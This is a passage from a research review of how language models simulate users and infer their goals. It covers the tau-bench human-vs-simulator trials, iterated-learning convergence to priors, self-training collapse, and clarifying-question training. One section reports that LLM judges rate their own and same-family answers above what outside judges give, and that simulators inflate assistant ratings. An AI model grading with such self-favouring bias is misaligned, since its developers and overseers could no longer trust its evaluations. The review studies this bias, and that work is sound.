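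GPT-4o had its second-worst result when another copy of it played the customer. It should have had its best result there if two copies of one model were unusually good at interpreting each other. This is only one pairing, and different models may simulate customers in much the same way, in which case swapping one for another would not reveal the mistakes they share.

The researchers then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. Each participant did four, using the written instructions with names and personality traits removed. To select the 18, the researchers ran every task five times with GPT-4o in both roles. They grouped the tasks into six levels of difficulty by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each level.

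The assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, compared with 50% with simulated customers on the same tasks. These averages hide larger differences, which the researchers measured with a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|, where the sum runs over the difficulty levels

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. The error is 0 if the two rates match at every level, and gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. On the hardest tasks, the assistant never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. At the fourth level the gap was reversed, with success rates of 60% for simulated customers and 39.0% for Americans. The overall error for Americans was 15.1 points.

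| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

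The 11-point gap in success between the two American dialects remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% to 33.4%), although that group had only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. All the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of the other dialect were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Success did not differ significantly between countries.

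The gap in calibration error is partly the same finding in another form. The researchers compared every group with the same simulated results, which averaged 50%. A group with a success rate of 39.4% must therefore have an error of at least about 10.6 points, however the gaps are spread across the levels. Chance would also produce an error of roughly 5 points in a group of 40 people, even if the simulator were perfect, so small differences between age groups or countries mean little.

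Simulated customers also used polite phrases more often than people did (in 39.2% of turns, compared with 19.9%) and asked questions roughly twice as often. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated customers, and judged who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, but only 40.0% of those with simulated customers. They attribute the difference to people's ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance. A good assistant has to cope with some of this, and they might well have blamed the teacher who wanted the text to stay "the way it was".

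### A trial with 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with GPT-5.2 as the assistant and either a person or a model as the customer. They used 451 people in the United States and 31 models. Three different people did each task, in separate batches, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from each other.

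They combined their results into a User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100. Four of these compare how customers behave: their style, how they give information, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react when something goes wrong. The fifth is 100 minus a calibration error like the one above, and the sixth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's. The researchers scored each kind of behaviour with this formula:

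similarity = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h), where m is the simulator's rate and h is the human rate

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while batches of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Simulators were generally more cooperative than people and more like one another. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, while GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. When the assistant asked one person for a name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the assistant opened the wrong flight booking. The person repeated that it was the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested a way forward.

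Simulated psychiatric patients are also too uniform. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire, and the models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, and Claude Opus 4 (59.2) scored below Claude 3 Haiku (61.8). OpenAI's GPT series was the exception, rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. These results give little reason to assume that the newer models now available play customers better just because they are more capable.

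A model can score low on the index without giving misleading success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between batches of people. A developer who only wants to know how often an assistant succeeds might reasonably use it to simulate users, but it would be a poor choice for testing how the assistant copes with curt or annoyed customers.

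Simulators can also rate the assistant after a conversation, and GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than people did in most respects. Its ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for how human the assistant seemed and by 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task.

Participants also often disagreed with the benchmark's score, judging the assistant successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0. Some were probably mistaken, since a customer can't see the shop's database. Others may have got a good result that the answer key didn't allow.

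The human data also depended on a model's judgment, because the researchers used GPT-5 to check whether participants had played their roles properly and kept only the conversations it passed. In a sample that a researcher also checked, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 conversations the researcher accepted. If it tended to reject people who behaved unusually, the remaining conversations would look more like a model's version of a customer, and the true gap would be larger than the one reported.

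### Whether simulated users make assistants look better

In the trial by Zhou and colleagues, the assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. But Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation understated success on the hardest tasks and overstated it on easier ones.

These findings are compatible. On average, simulation overstated success in the earlier trial too, by about 5 points for Americans, although not for speakers of Standard American English. That trial used equal numbers of tasks from every level of difficulty. In the full set of shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 68% of the time with a simulated customer, so easier tasks are more common there and hard tasks would offset less of the overstatement on easier ones.

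Chance may also partly explain why simulation appears to understate success on hard tasks. Seshadri and colleagues used the same five runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to measure success with simulated customers. If the assistant's true success rate with simulated customers on a task is 20%, it has about a one in three chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the hardest group with a recorded rate of 0%. The assistant would then seem to do better with real people even if its true success rate with them were also 20%. Chance can similarly make simulation seem to overstate success on the easiest tasks. When the researchers reran the tasks with a less polite simulator, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level, though the new prompt may have caused some of those changes. Zhou and colleagues set each task's difficulty by averaging over all their simulators, which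 reduces the effect of chance.

The evidence that simulated users overstate an assistant's performance on average is therefore stronger than the evidence that they understate it on hard tasks. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* also found an overstatement. When it replaced each human participant in a trial of medical advice with a simulated one, the assistants scored higher, and the results correlated only weakly with those from real people. Developers can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed number of points, because its size and even its direction depend on the simulator and on the users.

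Some simulators make assistants look worse. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work by Tarek Naous and colleagues, who trained user simulators on real people's messages. Assistants did substantially worse with these more realistic users, which the survey interprets as a sign that cooperative simulators hide weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to imitate users or speak like people, and assistants succeeded less often with all four than with real people. The researchers suspect that these models were bad at following the task. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. A lower success rate alone therefore does not show that a simulator is realistic.

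### Which part of the circle these trials measure

Both τ-bench trials replaced the model playing the customer with a person and kept the assistant, goals and scoring the same, so any difference in success beyond chance must come from how the customer behaved. In terms of Bayes' rule, the trials test the likelihoods that the model assumes. In the larger trial, simulators overstated the assistant's average success rate by up to 14 points, and the calibration error reached 34 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Errors this large could change a developer's decision. The generous ratings from GPT-5.1 reveal a separate error in how a model judges a conversation afterwards. A test in which one model plays the user and grades the assistant would be vulnerable to both errors.

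The trials provide almost no evidence about the prior or the hypothesis set, because the researchers gave participants their goals. The person playing Mei Davis and the model playing her start from the same paragraph, which includes what she wants if she can't have everything. Seshadri and colleagues told participants not to make up information beyond their instructions. Real customers may not have decided what they would settle for, and some want things that no task writer thought of. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from having a real need.

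### Users with goals of their own

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 40 people shopped with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. The researchers set the tasks, such as finding a monitor for under $400, but participants chose products by their own taste. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then repeated each person's tasks, using a description of that person's background, shopping habits, personality and daily routine.

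The simulated shoppers matched people well on whether to buy, scoring 0.9 out of 1, but every participant bought something, so a simulator that always bought would have scored 1. A simulated shopper chose the same product as its human counterpart in only one of the 80 sessions (1.3%). An exact match is hard to achieve when a shop sells so many similar monitors, and the researchers didn't check how often people would repeat their own choices. The simulated shoppers also made less varied choices, with 45% duplicating another's, compared with 23% for people. They rarely mentioned frustration, while one human participant complained that Rufus had got their gender wrong and shown them the wrong clothes.

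Unlike those participants, who had to go shopping, the people Chen (2026) studied in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* were free to lose interest. The data were 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the parent's profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the parent's next message, and compared that with the parent's actual message. A language model labelled both messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding.

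Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages showed the parent considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. One parent wrote "Busy", where the simulator asked about the price. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real messages and 75.2% of simulated ones showed the parent considering a purchase, so pitching would look far more effective in simulation than it was with real parents.

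The simulated messages were too keen by 0.40 steps for parents who didn't pay and by 0.09 for parents who did. After Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the messages were too keen by 0.10 steps for parents who didn't pay and not keen enough by 0.19 for parents who did. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion is too harsh, because the simulator had no access to the outcome of each conversation. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far. One is about to ask the price and will later pay, while the other is about to say "busy" and leave. A perfect simulator would give each reply half the time, so its replies would look too keen for the parent who left and not keen enough for the one who paid. Chen found this pattern after the instruction. The missing outcome can't explain why the original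 simulator's replies were too keen on average across both groups. Both results come from one service, and a language model did all the labelling.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used 351 real sessions in which people worked on their own projects, such as apps, games and designs. A simulated user replayed each session with a different assistant, using a profile based on the original conversation. The researchers ranked nine assistants by how satisfied users seemed. The best of six simulators put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of assistants in the same order as real users did. But the same language model labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes in that model's labelling.

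They also deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, for instance by swapping the user's goal or telling it to approve broken work, to test whether existing measures of realism would detect the faults. A behavioural index adapted from the one by Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none of them. That index compares groups of users on traits such as politeness, which need not change when a user pursues the wrong goal. New measures by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten faults, but they had designed these measures in response to the failures of the older ones.

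In one replay without a deliberate fault, the real user wanted to start a YouTube channel without showing their face and had settled on alternate history as the topic. The simulated user chose internet mysteries instead, then asked for a name, logo and banner to match. The replay got full marks on two older measures but counted as a major change of goal on the new one. It is unclear which result was right, because the real user had picked the topic from the assistant's suggestions and might have picked something else if a different assistant had suggested other topics.

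The new measures rely on language models to judge what the original user wanted, so they can repeat a model's misreading.

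## How a mistaken interpretation can confirm itself

Suppose the teacher gives up, accepts the corrected paragraph and types the spelling mistakes back in by hand. The log of that conversation ends without a complaint, just as it would if the teacher had been happy with the result. In this way a mistaken guess can produce evidence in its own favour, and it can do so in three loops:

- Within a conversation, the assistant acts on its guess and counts the user's acquiescence as agreement.
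- Across training rounds, a new model learns from labels that an older model wrote, or from users that an older model simulated.
- Across society, people learn what assistants understand and drop or reword their other requests, and later models learn from the requests that remain.

Researchers have seen parts of the first loop in real use. The evidence for the second comes from theory and experiments, and the evidence for the third comes from theory, simulation and one ambiguous set of chat logs.

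### Silence counted as agreement

In Potts and Sudhof's sample, users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations. Suppose the same rate applies to each bad reply, and that users raise no objection to 95% of good ones. Silence is then only 1.2 times as likely after a good reply as after a bad one (0.95 divided by 0.79), so it is weak evidence that the assistant guessed right. If the assistant is built on the assumption that four in five unhappy users object, it will calculate a ratio of almost 5 instead. Starting from 70% confidence in its guess, it would reach 99.6% after three replies without an objection, when the correct figure is about 80%. Even 80% is too high, because a user who didn't object the first time probably won't object later.

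Microsoft's researchers watched this loop in the 1990s, when human advisers took users' interest in wrong advice as a sign that the advisers had guessed correctly. For language models, the evidence from real use covers only parts of the loop. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark, takes its six types of failure from anonymised conversations with a deployed assistant, so assistants do lose track of conversations in practice. But neither *Hy-MultiTurn* nor Potts and Sudhof's work measured whether an assistant becomes more confident when a user says nothing.

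### Early guesses that persist

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a model learns what a user wants one piece at a time. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. They prepared 600 tasks of six kinds and simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models.

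Every model did worse when the information came in pieces, and scores fell by 39% on average. When the same pieces came in a single message, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main problem. In coding and maths, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first proposed a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. Models also tended to build on earlier answers instead of discarding them, and their final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete request.

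Laban and Hayashi conclude that models make assumptions early and then rely on them too heavily. The comparison of early and late answers does not prove this, because models may answer early on tasks that would have gone badly anyway. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the cause more directly by replacing all the assistant's earlier replies in finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models' own earlier replies explain little of the average loss.

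The model's earlier replies matter more in some conversations. Deleting every reply also deletes useful work, so Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure overstates the benefit, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and had chosen conversations with poor results, some of which would have improved on any rerun. But in a check on one model, the edits helped more than rerunning the conversation unchanged.

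Newer models have the same difficulty. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Splitting a task across messages lowered average accuracy from 91.7% to 55.4%. When the user also suggested a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then rejected it, accuracy fell by another 8.1 points, although the task hadn't changed. The new errors often contained the rejected idea. Longer conversations account for part of this drop, since adding two neutral clarifications lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 85% on coding in every version. But if the teacher wondered aloud about a more formal tone and then decided against it, an assistant might still write more formally.

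The users in these three studies never point out a wrong assumption. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations, because real users may never supply all the information. But real conversations could also go better, because a real user can say "that's not what I meant".

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models get lost because of a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not because they lack ability. Training results support this view. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, had small open models learn from their own responses to the complete request. When requests were split across messages, the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. A model can therefore learn usefully from itself if the training includes outside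 information, in this case the full request.

### What happens when models learn only from each other

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied chains of learners with no such outside information. Each learner sees some data, chooses a hypothesis about what produced it, and then produces new data for the next learner, much as each generation learns a language from the last. They proved that if learners choose each hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior, the chain converges to their shared prior, regardless of what the first learner saw.

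The main step of the proof is short. Suppose that at some point in the chain each hypothesis h occurs with its prior probability P(h). The data d that the next learner sees then has its average probability under the prior, P(d). The probability that this learner chooses h is:

Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h), where both sums run over all possible data

So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. Standard results show that it also gets there from any starting point, as long as it can move between all the hypotheses. Intuitively, the original data counts once, while the prior counts again in every round.

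The same thing could happen to a model's picture of its users. Suppose people have either goal A or goal B, and half of them have B. A model gives B a prior of 0.1 and sees one message from each user, which points to the user's real goal 80% of the time. After a message that points to B, the posterior for B is:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

After a message that points to A, the posterior probability of goal B is 2.7%. Half the messages point each way, so a model that samples from the posteriors for the two kinds of message assigns goal B to 16.7% of users. The developer then simulates users in those proportions and gives their messages to a second model with the same prior, which assigns goal B to 11.1% of them. A third model assigns it to 10.2%. Each round moves the share assigned goal B about 83% of the remaining distance toward the prior.

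| Share of users assigned goal B | Sampling, messages 80% reliable | Sampling, messages 95% reliable | Always choosing the likelier goal, 80% reliable | Always choosing the likelier goal, 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First model | 16.7% | 34.2% | 0% | 50% |
| Second model | 11.1% | 24.7% | 0% | 50% |
| Third model | 10.2% | 18.9% | 0% | 50% |
| Long run | 10% | 10% | 0% | 50% |

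A model that always chooses the likelier goal can do even worse. At 80% reliability, goal A remains more likely whichever goal the message indicates, so goal B disappears in one round. At 95% reliability, the model always chooses the goal the message indicates and gets the right share, but only by luck, because the chain would end at 50% even if the true share were 10%.

For the chain to converge to the prior, the learners must share the same prior, know how reliable the messages are, and receive data only from the learner before them. The messages in this example must also contain some error, because the share would stay at 50% if they were perfectly reliable.

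Fresh data from people breaks the chain because each round then depends on the true share again, but it does not correct the prior by itself. A model that applied a prior of 0.1 to every new user would keep estimating that 16.7% of users have goal B. To reach 50%, it has to pool its data across users and revise the prior. If half of all messages point to B and messages are 80% reliable, half of the users must have goal B.

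### Using the loop to measure a model's prior

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used this convergence to estimate GPT-4's priors in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They told GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new current age at random between 1 and GPT-4's answer, and asked again. If GPT-4 samples from a posterior, its answers should drift towards its prior for how long men live. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps and used the same method for film takings, baking times, the strength of causes and the bias of coins. By eye, GPT-4's priors resembled those that psychologists had found in people. For example, both favoured coins that nearly always land heads or nearly always land tails.

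Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that the coin result need not reflect a prior. Suppose a model that is shown 7 heads in 10 tosses predicts 70 heads in the next 100. When the procedure repeats, chance moves the proportion up and down until a set of 10 tosses comes out all heads or all tails, and after that the proportion stays fixed. The final results look as if the model had a prior favoring trick coins, although it had none.

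Cui and Yu propose starting the chains from different points, since chains that recover a true prior should give the same result from any start. GPT-4o mini's results varied with the start, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around fair coins every time. GPT-4o passed the test by ending at all heads from every start, but Cui and Yu attribute this to its tendency to avoid predicting zero heads. On lifespans, every model they tested gave consistent results, though they did not retest GPT-4 itself.

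A developer could try the same method on goals. The model would infer the goal behind a message, write a message from someone with that goal, and repeat. The goals that remained would roughly show the model's prior assumptions about its users. But Zhu and Griffiths generated each new piece of data with a known formula. Here the model would write each new message, so the remaining goals might partly reflect how it tends to write.

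### Ten generations of self-training

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, deliberately trained language models on their own output. Two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, each wrote 50,000 passages. The researchers trained a fresh copy of each original model on its passages, had that copy write the next 50,000, and continued for ten generations. Rare grammatical constructions disappeared before common ones.

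One score, which measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar forms, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped after three generations would have seen an improvement and could have missed the damage. In another version of the experiment, a separate model rated the passages on tasks such as answering questions about them. Keeping the best 70% sustained the consistency score, but keeping a random 70% did not.

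The experiment is a reasonable parallel to a model that gradually loses rare goals, but it measured grammar and added no new human text. The filter also worked because its tasks tested whether a passage conveyed information. A filter that kept the simulated users a model rated most realistic could remove people like the teacher even faster.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A model's assumptions can also enter training through the grades it gives. Researchers have often found that models rate their own answers above others, but those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from differences in quality by comparing a model's scores with independent judgments of quality.

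*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. In a separate comparison, judges favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount. Showing judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the preference.

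The bias varies between judges. In *UDA* (2025), it ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some judges underrated their own work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier findings that the bias is stronger in models that better recognise their own writing and grows when a model repeatedly revises its own answers. Using a different judge may not remove the bias, because judges also favour models that behave like them, according to research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

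These studies concern preferences among answers, and none tested whether a judge approves of a wrong guess about a user's goal. A judge seems likely to approve when it would have made the same guess, as in the earlier example of a model that grades its own conversation with a simulated teacher. Training on those grades would make the next model more likely to correct the spelling.

### When real feedback supports a wrong belief

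Feedback from real users can also fail to correct a model, because the assistant's behaviour affects which feedback it gets. Suppose an assistant gives only short answers, and 70% of users approve of them. It estimates that only 40% would approve of long answers, when 80% would. Its conversations confirm its estimate for short answers but never test its estimate for long ones. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. An occasional long answer would be enough to end it, because users' reactions would show that the estimate was too low.

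Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe a more stubborn problem, in which the learner does not even consider the true explanation. A Berk-Nash equilibrium has two conditions. The learner does what is best given its beliefs, and of all the beliefs it considers possible, it holds the one that best fits the results of its own behaviour. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier theorems, weighted by how often the learner takes each action:

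K(σ,θ) = Σ σ(x) D(x,θ), where σ(x) is how often the learner takes action x, D(x,θ) is the divergence between the true results of x and those that belief θ predicts, and the sum runs over all actions

The learner holds the belief θ with the lowest K. An action it never takes has zero weight in K, so mistaken beliefs about that action do not raise K. Esponda and Pouzo proved that at least one such equilibrium always exists in their setting, and that any learner whose behaviour settles down reaches one.

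Suppose the assistant considers only two theories. In the first, users like brevity, so 80% approve of short answers and 40% approve of long ones. In the second, users like detail, and the figures are reversed. The true figures are still 70% for short answers and 80% for long ones. An assistant that gives only short answers sees 70% approval. This is closer to the brevity theory's 80% than to the detail theory's 40%, so the assistant keeps its answers short.

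Experimenting may not help. If the developer made the assistant give long answers to 30% of its users, the brevity theory would still fit the combined results better than the detail theory. The detail theory would fit better only once long answers reached about 32%. This is another form of the earlier problem of the missing goal, and adding a third theory with the true figures would solve it at once.

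Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. Performance varies by chance, so a student usually does better after a bad performance and worse after a good one, whatever the instructor says. An instructor who overlooks this concludes that criticism improves performance and praise harms it, and becomes too critical, despite having used both. An assistant that apologises whenever a user seems annoyed could make the same mistake, concluding that apologies work when the annoyance would often have faded anyway.

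These results concern idealised learners, and the assistants in the examples are hypothetical. In practice, developers can avoid the simplest version of the trap by deliberately varying an assistant's behaviour and asking users about options they rarely see.

### What happens when people adapt

Users also affect which evidence reaches a model. Suppose 1% of users want their spelling mistakes kept and ask for this, but each year half of those still asking give up. After three years, only about one user in 800 asks, although one in 100 still wants it. A model that learned from that year's logs would be right about how often users ask, but if it treated requests as a measure of what people want, it would underestimate this group by a factor of eight. Collecting more logs would not reveal the error, but a survey of the users might.

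The best-developed work on loops of this size concerns opinions, not requests. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes people who tell an assistant what they think, hear back a blend of everyone's opinions, and mistake it for independent support. If the evidence favors an opinion 3 to 1, someone who counts it twice will treat it as 9 to 1. The assistant then learns from this more confident opinion and passes it on.

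In their mathematical model, one assistant and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. The assistant gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the assistant's a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if:

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for the group to lock in a false answer. The condition looks easy to meet because the assistant treats each person as a separate source. If it gave all 100 people a combined weight of 1, lock-in would occur only if people trusted the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

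They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that had read everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. The copies' instructions specified how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence, so the simulation shows how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is among people.

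Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a year-long record of a free site offering ChatGPT models. They measured how varied users' messages were on morality, politics and religion, and looked for changes when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Over the whole year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

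The researchers describe this as early evidence and say they aren't sure what caused the drops. A new version of a model differs in many ways besides what it has learned from users, and people may use it for different tasks. Less varied messages about politics also don't show that anyone has stopped asking for something the model misinterprets. Qiu and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. The same tool could test whether people stop making a request after an assistant has misinterpreted it several times.

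## Attempts to correct the model's picture of people

A remedy can correct a model's picture of people only if it brings in information the model did not already supply, such as a user's answer or a record of what people chose. Telling a model to think harder about unusual users doesn't do this, because the model would still rely on the same picture that left them out. Consistent with this, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that steering internal representations worked when users had stated their identity and mostly failed when they hadn't.

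### Asking the user

A model can get new information about a person's goal by asking that person. In a study of 388 people, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, 2023) had GPT-4 question some participants for five minutes about which articles they like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would answer new questions on the same subject, and the researchers compared its predictions with the person's own answers.

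Questioning people improved the predictions on all three subjects, but on email addresses only one of the three styles of questioning made a statistically significant difference. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on every subject, though not always significantly. People found the questions no more demanding than writing. The paragraphs could also mislead, as when one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but then accepted one ending in .edu.

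This test avoids most of the circularity because the person makes the final judgment. Replacing the participants with personas played by GPT-4 is cheaper but does not have this advantage. When the researchers tried it, the simulation worked well for articles and email addresses but not for the moral questions.

The preferences in the study were also fairly common. Disagreement on the test questions averaged 0.77 bits of entropy, which is what a 77–23 split would give, while a preference that one person in a hundred holds would give 0.08 bits.

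The assistant could ask the teacher who wants the spelling mistakes kept whether to keep them. Suppose 95% of people with this goal would answer "yes", as would 0.5% of everyone else. A "yes" is then 190 times as likely from someone with the goal, and it raises the probability that the teacher has it from 1% to 66%. Without the question, raising the probability above 50% took five messages that each favored the goal by 3 to 1, or 26 that each favored it by 1.2 to 1.

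But the model has to think of the question. If it asks whether the teacher prefers a formal or a chatty tone, people with either goal will give much the same answers, and the probability stays at 1%. The standard way to choose a question is by its value of information:

V(a) = E[max E(U|h,a,o)] − max E(U|h)

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the answer, and U measures how well the result serves the user. Each maximum is over the results the assistant could produce, and the outer average is over the answers it expects. The formula compares the best result the assistant can expect if it has the answer with the best it can expect if it doesn't.

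These expectations all come from the assistant's own beliefs. If its prior for the teacher's goal is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, a misreading has to be 100 times as bad before asking a question seems worthwhile. The more a model underrates a user's goal, the less likely it is to ask the question that user needs.

### Training a model to ask better questions

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant without relying on its own estimate of how useful a question is. They started with detailed, human-written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each one into details, and a program hid between 1 and 15 of them. Another model wrote a short request from the rest. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, then questioned a simulated user who had the full description and answered only what it asked. Afterward,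 the assistant wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that the description contained.

Before training, the assistant recovered 14.8% of the hidden details by guessing and 27.7% when it could ask one question per detail. After training, it recovered 13.6% by guessing and 78.2% by asking, so training had improved its questions but not its guesses.

The researchers then tested it on 76 people, who each tried to get six photographs recreated, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. Both assistants asked up to 15 questions, and people could stop at any point.

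| Average per photograph | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in all questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity between the generated picture and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and got closer to the photograph, although they had more to read and write. Among people who answered one question or none, the two assistants did not differ significantly, which suggests that the improvement came from the answers.

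This remedy brings in outside information, first from the people who described the photographs and then from the participants. But during training, language models still wrote the requests, played the user and judged the descriptions, so the assistant learned to question a model's idea of a user. The skill still carried over to people, which is encouraging. However, the participants had the photograph in front of them, while real users may not know what they want until they see a bad result. The participants also never saw the description the assistant wrote from their answers, so they could not correct it if the assistant had misread an answer.

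### Training on recorded human choices

A developer can also correct the human model before any conversation starts by training it on what people have done. The largest attempt is *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). The researchers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The table shows each model's score, converted into the probability it typically gave to the choice a person actually made (a geometric mean).

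| Test | Centaur | Unmodified Llama | Psychologists' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar experiment with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar experiment with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject not in the training data | 19% | 15% | none |

Training on human data improved the predictions every time, including for experiments that were not in the training data. But the results for unmodified Llama are also good evidence for trusting a language model rather than a designer. With no training on these choices, Llama almost matched models that psychologists had built to predict them. When a third option was added, it did much better than the psychologists' model, which barely beat the 33% expected from random guessing.

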